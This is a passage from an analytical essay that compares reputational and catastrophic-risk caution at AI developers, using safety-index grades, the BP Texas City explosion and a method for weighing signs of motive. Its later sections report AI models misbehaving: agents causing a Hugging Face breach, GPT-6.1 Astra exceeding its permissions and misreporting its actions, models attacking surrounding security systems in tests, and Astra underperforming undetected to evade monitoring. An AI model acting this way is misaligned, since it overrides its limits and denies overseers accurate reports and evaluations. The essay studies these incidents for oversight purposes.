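| Alibaba Cloud | C- | 4.5 | F | 6.5 |
| Meta | D- | 6.5 | F | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek | D- | 6.5 | F | 6.5 |
| xAI | F | 8.5 | F | 6.5 |
| Mistral | F | 8.5 | F | 6.5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With ties, it is the ordinary correlation between the ranks. Each rank's distance from the average rank of 5 gives

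*ρ* = 41.25 ÷ √(58 × 42) ≈ 0.84,

where 41.25 is the sum of the products of the two distances for each company, and 58 and 42 are the sums of their squares.

The correlation of 0.84 depends almost entirely on the same three companies coming top on both measures. The other six all failed existential safety, so the grades cannot show whether those that did better on current harms were also slightly better on catastrophe. Randomly assigning the existential-safety grades would put the same three companies on top about once in 84 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but there are several other possible ones.

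The same seven reviewers graded both subjects, so a reviewer impressed by a company's work on one might have marked it generously on the other. Outsiders can't check this because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Companies that publish more also give reviewers more to reward. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, which publishes the weights of its models, objected that the Index did not suit its way of developing AI. Money may matter too, since a rich company can afford staff for both kinds of work.

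The correlation also describes companies at one moment, while spillover is a change over time. A company might do well on both measures because its leaders care about both, and we could learn little from that about what happens when one caution loses credibility. The grades are evidence against the idea that companies protect against one kind of harm by neglecting the other. If that were common, the companies that did best on current harms should have been among the worst on existential safety.

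The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had middling grades for current harms but failed existential safety. Neither had published a frontier safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute attributed their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. Chinese rules require public chatbots to avoid politically forbidden output, so both companies had strong reasons to keep strict content limits and never went through a retreat like Google's. Keeping those limits had not led them to publish comparable plans for catastrophe. If reputational caution normally supported catastrophic-risk caution, they should have done better on existential safety. However, two companies under one government are a small sample, and they may have done unpublished work.

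### The cases against the hypotheses

The hypotheses differ on what would happen if competition eased. The common-cause hypothesis predicts that both kinds of caution would recover, but competition never eased for long enough to test this.

The table below sets the main cases against each hypothesis. "No test" means that the case could not have counted much either way.

| Case | Spillover | Common cause | Separation |
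|---|---|---|---|
| Google after ChatGPT | Weakly for: it weakened reviews that could have covered severe harm | For: staff blamed the race with OpenAI, and Google published a model card late | For: it built and extended a separate framework |
| Meta | No test before 2025: it had shown little catastrophic-risk caution | Weakly for: its framework makes allowance for what rivals have released | For: it automated reviews of ordinary harm while adopting rules for weapons |
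| OpenAI and GPT-2 | Against, though commercial interest also explains the later restrictions | No test: OpenAI had few close rivals in 2019 | No test: both the warning and the mockery concerned misuse |
| OpenAI, 2025–2026 | Weakly for: it moved persuasion out of its framework after loosening its content rules | Mixed: it added a clause about rivals but later held back a model despite them | For: it allowed freer political speech and restricted hacking |
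| xAI | No test: it had no stricter period to compare | Weakly for: it published its safety documents late while trying to catch up | Weakly for: a Grok model judged biological risk well despite loose content rules |
| Anthropic | Against: it weakened its pause promise without a similar retreat on content | For: it made delay depend on what rivals do | Partly for: it kept classifiers aimed only at weapons |
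| British and American governments | Weakly for: both dropped the word "safety", and the US revoked compulsory test reports along with rules on bias | Weakly for: both wanted growth and feared falling behind | For: both cut work on bias and kept tests for weapons |

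## How an observer can tell the two apart

Many of these judgements depend on which kind of caution a company was exercising, and outsiders seldom have enough evidence to tell. The oil industry once had similar difficulty telling two kinds of safety apart, and began to measure them separately after an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005.

### Low injury rates at Texas City

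According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators restarting part of a BP refinery pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without drawing any off. The gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled. Liquid escaped through a stack that was open to the air, formed a vapour cloud and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Everyone who died was in or near temporary office trailers, some of which BP had placed very close to the equipment.

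At the Board's urging, BP appointed outside experts, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, including neighbours.

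BP had worked hard on personal safety, and in July 2004 the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to a senior executive. But between 2002 and 2004 the number of times hazardous material escaped from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 a year to 607. Over the same period, the share of repairs and other process safety tasks completed on time fell from 95% to 79%. The manager responsible said this share had fallen since 2003, when BP stopped counting it towards bonuses.

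The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP's executives considered intervening further at Texas City but held off because injury rates had improved. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions, and that this gave it "a false sense of confidence". Other companies and the federal workplace safety regulator used injury rates in the same way. The regulator concentrated on sites where many workers got hurt, so it paid less attention to rare disasters.

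An injury rate shows little about how severe the injuries were. BP's formula counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. Similarly, Google's safety score for LaMDA was zero for both an obscenity and instructions for an assault.

Consultants who surveyed 1,080 of the refinery's staff shortly before the explosion reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought that managers worried too much about seat belts. The consultants explained that managers were judged on injuries during their own time in the job, while the results of neglecting equipment might appear only under their successors. In Michael Power's terms, the managers were attending to their own secondary risk. Their work on personal safety still had value, since a contractor at the refinery had died in a fall in May 2004, but it could not replace equipment maintenance.

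### The indicators that followed

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the industry and its unions to agree on separate measures of process safety. According to the Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, then published a guide in December 2007, and the American Petroleum Institute issued a standard in April 2010. The standard sorts indicators into four tiers. Companies can report the top two publicly nationwide, and they use the other two inside individual plants.

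Some of the indicators are "lagging", meaning they count failures such as leaks. Others are "leading" and show whether a company is keeping up its defences, for example by inspecting equipment on time.

An AI developer could separate its measures in the same way. Its rate of offensive answers would correspond to the injury rate. Lagging indicators of severe risk could include the number of times users got past its weapons safeguards or its agents escaped from a test environment. Overdue security repairs would be a leading indicator. The comparison has limits. A refinery can have hundreds of leaks a year, and engineers understand how a leak becomes an explosion. AI companies have recorded far fewer comparable failures, and nobody knows how well those failures predict a catastrophe.

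Separate indicators also distinguish between harms and not between motives. BP could have tracked every leak purely because it feared prosecution.

### When the motive matters

For many purposes, only the effect of a restriction matters. A hospital that avoids a cyberattack is equally safe whether the developer blocked the attacker out of conscience or fear of bad press. Someone deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough today doesn't need to know the developer's motive either.

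The company's motive helps predict what it will do next, because fear of blame can fade while the danger remains. But a company that fears the harm itself may also lift the restriction if it decides that restraint alone achieves nothing. Motive would matter much less if an enforceable law required the restriction, because the company would not be free to change its mind.

### Seven signs

The following signs combine lessons from the earlier cases and Texas City, and are not an established test. Some mainly help identify the harm a company is guarding against, and others its motive.

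1. What harm does the company name, and who would bear it? A company worried about catastrophe should be able to explain how its model could contribute to deaths or huge losses among strangers. Announcements, research papers and system cards contain this evidence, but it is the easiest to fake, because mentioning weapons costs nothing. What executives tell their own staff is often more revealing, as when Jeff Dean cited "reputational risk" at Google's company-wide meeting.

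2. Did a capability test or public attention trigger the decision? An observer can compare the dates of the test, the decision and any scandal. Meta removed its rule allowing romantic chats with children only after a reporter asked about it. A company could fake the right order by commissioning a test after making up its mind, or by keeping a bad result quiet until a convenient moment.

3. Does the limit also bind the company's own staff, its business customers and the security of its model weights? A model that can attack a power grid is dangerous in the hands of a thief or a careless employee, whereas a rude answer inside the office rarely reaches the press. Customer terms, safety frameworks and employees' accounts show how far a limit extends. A company could announce strict internal rules and then exempt most of its projects. Protecting the weights is weak evidence by itself, because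 companies also want to keep them from competitors.

4. Does the limit hold where the company would escape blame? Suppose that a developer sells its model through a partner that puts its own name on the product. Researchers could buy access from both and compare the safeguards. This would be unusually direct evidence of motive, but it is hard to obtain, because a company that expects researchers to check can tighten the services they are likely to buy. Leaks, lawsuits and unannounced inspections are better sources.

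5. What ends the restraint, a test result or a rival's launch? The release announcement should show what changed since the company imposed the limit. Anthropic released the first Claude within four months of ChatGPT, after its main reason for waiting had largely gone. A company could disguise a competitive decision by repeating a test until the model passed, or by lowering the standard just in time. This is harder if it published its conditions for release beforehand.

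6. Who can veto a release? Catastrophic-risk caution is more credible where people who assess severe risk can block a launch, and less so where product or publicity staff have the last word. Frameworks describe the formal arrangements, and former employees can say whether anyone has used them. A company could create a committee that never refuses anything, or reward its members for launching on time. The missed repairs at Texas City are a reason to ask what bonuses depend on.

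7. What does the company give up? It might lose sales, computing power or a technical lead, and its accounts and rivals' release dates give some idea of how much. It could fake a sacrifice by "withholding" a model that was unfinished or too expensive to run. Even a genuine sacrifice shows only that the company took some risk seriously, since firms also spend heavily to protect their brands.

### Combining the signs

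No single sign settles the matter, and adding up the number that favour each side would treat strong and weak evidence alike. A better method starts from the odds that an observer would give before looking at the sign:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the sign if catastrophic-risk caution was the main motive, divided by the probability of seeing it if reputational caution was. A ratio of 1 means the sign doesn't help tell the two motives apart.

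Take an invented case. An observer thinks that reputational caution is three times as likely as catastrophic-risk caution to explain a company's decision to withhold a model, so the prior odds are 1 to 3. The observer then learns that the company has also stopped its own staff from using the model. Perhaps 60% of companies worried about catastrophe would do that, but only 15% of those worried about their image. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 15 = 4, which gives

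*1/3 × 4 = 4/3*.

The odds are now 4 to 3 in favour of catastrophic-risk caution. If these are the only two possible motives, its probability has risen from 25% to about 57%.

Suppose the company has also encrypted the model's weights. On its own, encryption might also have a likelihood ratio of 4, and multiplying again would raise the probability to 84%. But both measures may come from a single security order. If 90% of the companies that bar their staff would encrypt the weights whatever their motive, encryption is no further evidence of motive once the observer knows about the bar. The second ratio is 90 ÷ 90 = 1, and the probability stays at 57%. Signs that come from the same decision or the same press release need this correction.

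Faking weakens a sign in a similar way. If companies learned that barring staff impressed people, half of those worried about their image might do it. The ratio would fall from 4 to 1.2, and the probability would reach only 29%.

A company's silence about whether its staff can still use the model doesn't show that they can. If the observer knew they could, the ratio would be 40 ÷ 85, and the probability of catastrophic-risk caution would fall to about 14%.

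The percentages are guesses, and two careful people could choose very different ones. Choosing them is still useful because it makes an observer consider how likely the same act would be under the other motive. The method also compares only the motives the observer has thought of. If a company withheld its model because it was short of chips, for example, both percentages describe the wrong explanations.

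### LaMDA and the two Astra models

The table shows which kind of caution each sign favours in three cases. "Both predict it" means either motive could easily have led to the same act.

| Sign | LaMDA, 2022 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Reputational | Catastrophic-risk | Both predict it |
| Trigger | Reputational | Catastrophic-risk, weakly | Both predict it |
| How far the limit extends | Reputational, weakly | Catastrophic-risk | Reputational, weakly |
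| Conduct where blame is unlikely | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| What ended the restraint | Reputational | Catastrophic-risk, weakly | Both predict it; not known to have ended |
| Who could veto | Not known | Both predict it | Catastrophic-risk, weakly |
| What the company gave up | Both predict it | Both predict it | Both predict it |

LaMDA is the easiest case to judge. Google's safety rules for it mostly concerned offence, bad advice and falsehood, and no published test of a catastrophic capability led to the restriction. Google's staff could talk to the model while the public could not, and Google relaxed its restraint after ChatGPT succeeded. Catastrophic-risk caution is therefore a poor explanation. It is harder to tell reputational caution from sincere concern about ordinary harm, because researchers who worried about stereotypes would also have named those harms and wanted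 to keep the model from the public. ChatGPT's launch is slight evidence for reputational caution, since its popularity did not make a biased answer from LaMDA any less harmful to the person it insulted.

GPT-6 Astra looks very different. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI attributed its decision to evaluations from the previous few days and to expert assessments, and wrote that it had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. That left little time to choose a convenient date for the announcement. OpenAI also restricted network access for work on the model, strengthened the protection of its weights and paused internal activities that did not meet the new rules.

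The Hugging Face breach makes the trigger harder to interpret, because it had become public the month before and OpenAI cited it alongside the test result. A company worried about another scandal would also have isolated its tests and monitored its agents, so the limits on internal work are weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than they would have been without the breach.

The limits on customers are more informative. OpenAI's own agents had caused the breach without any outside user asking them to. A company reacting only to that embarrassment would have concentrated on containing its agents, but OpenAI also trained Astra to resist people who wanted help with hacking. OpenAI reported that in tests of attempts to get around the model's rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding about capability explains this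 training better than the scandal does. Fear of blame could still have played a part, since an attack by a criminal using Astra would have been a worse scandal than the first.

OpenAI's account of how it resumed training is also weak evidence of catastrophic-risk caution. The company says it restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, and kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It did not cite a competitor as a reason for restarting, but it judged for itself when it had met the requirements.

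OpenAI said it was monitoring all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, at "significant compute cost". According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while a task running through the programming interface that businesses use would stop. OpenAI would have accepted this expense and disruption to prevent an attack, but it might equally have accepted them to avoid being the company whose product caused one.

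The signs hardly separate the two motives in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the model exceeded its permissions and misreported what it had done. These faults would harm an ordinary customer first, although they could become catastrophic in a model with strong hacking skills. Internal tests revealed them, but OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents, due that week, and a lawsuit in which Florida's attorney general wanted to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. Such pressure would give a company good reason to drop a model that ignored its instructions, even if the company thought the danger was small.

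Rai reported that OpenAI's Saachi Jain said the company had a particularly high bar for models it released to users. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, which is a sensible way to fix the faults whatever the motive. But a higher standard for customers than for staff fits reputational caution slightly better, because the Hugging Face breach had shown that a model could do serious damage before release. This evidence is weak too, because OpenAI had separately paused most tool use by its most capable models that month.

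Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out, and OpenAI did not rush out its own model in response. That counts against the idea that rivals' launches alone determined OpenAI's decisions. It doesn't show which kind of caution was at work, since a company afraid of selling a defective product would also have waited. Most of the evidence is about as likely under one kind of caution as the other, so someone who distrusted OpenAI's motives before the decision has little reason to think differently now. Whatever the reason, the decision kept customers from getting a model that misreported its own actions.

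### What outsiders would need to see

The row on conduct where blame is unlikely has no evidence for any of the three models, and much of the rest depends on the companies' own statements. To tell the two kinds of caution apart more reliably, an outsider would need a dated record of the test results, the decision and any objections to it. The record should also include the conditions for release, written before anyone knew the results, and show who could still use the model in the meantime. Internal estimates of lost sales would help establish the cost. A count of near misses, such as blocked escapes and failed safeguards, would help track severe risk, as counting leaks does at a refinery.

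California's SB 53 gives observers some of the evidence they need to tell the two apart. Large developers must publish frameworks describing how they assess catastrophic risk, govern decisions about it, protect unreleased weights and handle danger from internal use. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also prohibits false statements about such risk and protects employees who report serious dangers, whose reports could reveal evidence that a company would prefer to hide.

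However, developers have to publish the report only when they release a model, so a developer that shelves a model does not have to publish one for it. The law therefore requires the least disclosure about the decisions whose motives are hardest to judge. Developers must also send California's emergency services office summaries of the risk from using their models internally, but the public does not get to read them. Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. The law does not require them to publish the minutes of a release decision or executives' reasons for rejecting a reviewer's advice.

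Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a more detailed report on severe risks. This resembles the refinery standard's division between public and internal indicators. There are good reasons to keep some details private, since publishing exactly how a model breaks into a browser would help attackers. But the public then has to rely on officials to notice when a company's explanation doesn't match its records.

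Outside evaluators can check whether the danger a company names is real. For Astra, OpenAI built tests based on the Hugging Face breach. In these tests, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far. Yet Mint reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation where it could tamper with software that others depended on. Both results may be right, because the tests differed, but OpenAI's results alone would have given readers too favourable a picture of Astra.

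Evaluators can also miss things. OpenAI disclosed that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. A model that did this unprompted could make a dangerous capability look weaker than it was, and a company might then lift a restriction in good faith. The disclosure is more believable because it was unflattering to OpenAI.

Most evaluators examine the model, not the release decision. They can report that a model is good at hacking, but they usually can't tell whether executives restricted it for that reason. METR and Redwood Research went further by examining OpenAI's internal systems after the summer's incidents. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, who could learn more if they are allowed to attend the meetings where executives decide on a release. So far the companies choose whom to admit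 and what to show them.

The Texas City investigation gives an idea of how much access it takes to establish motive. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which got this access only after the explosion, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews. From these it learned that executives had thought about intervening but decided against it because injury rates had improved.
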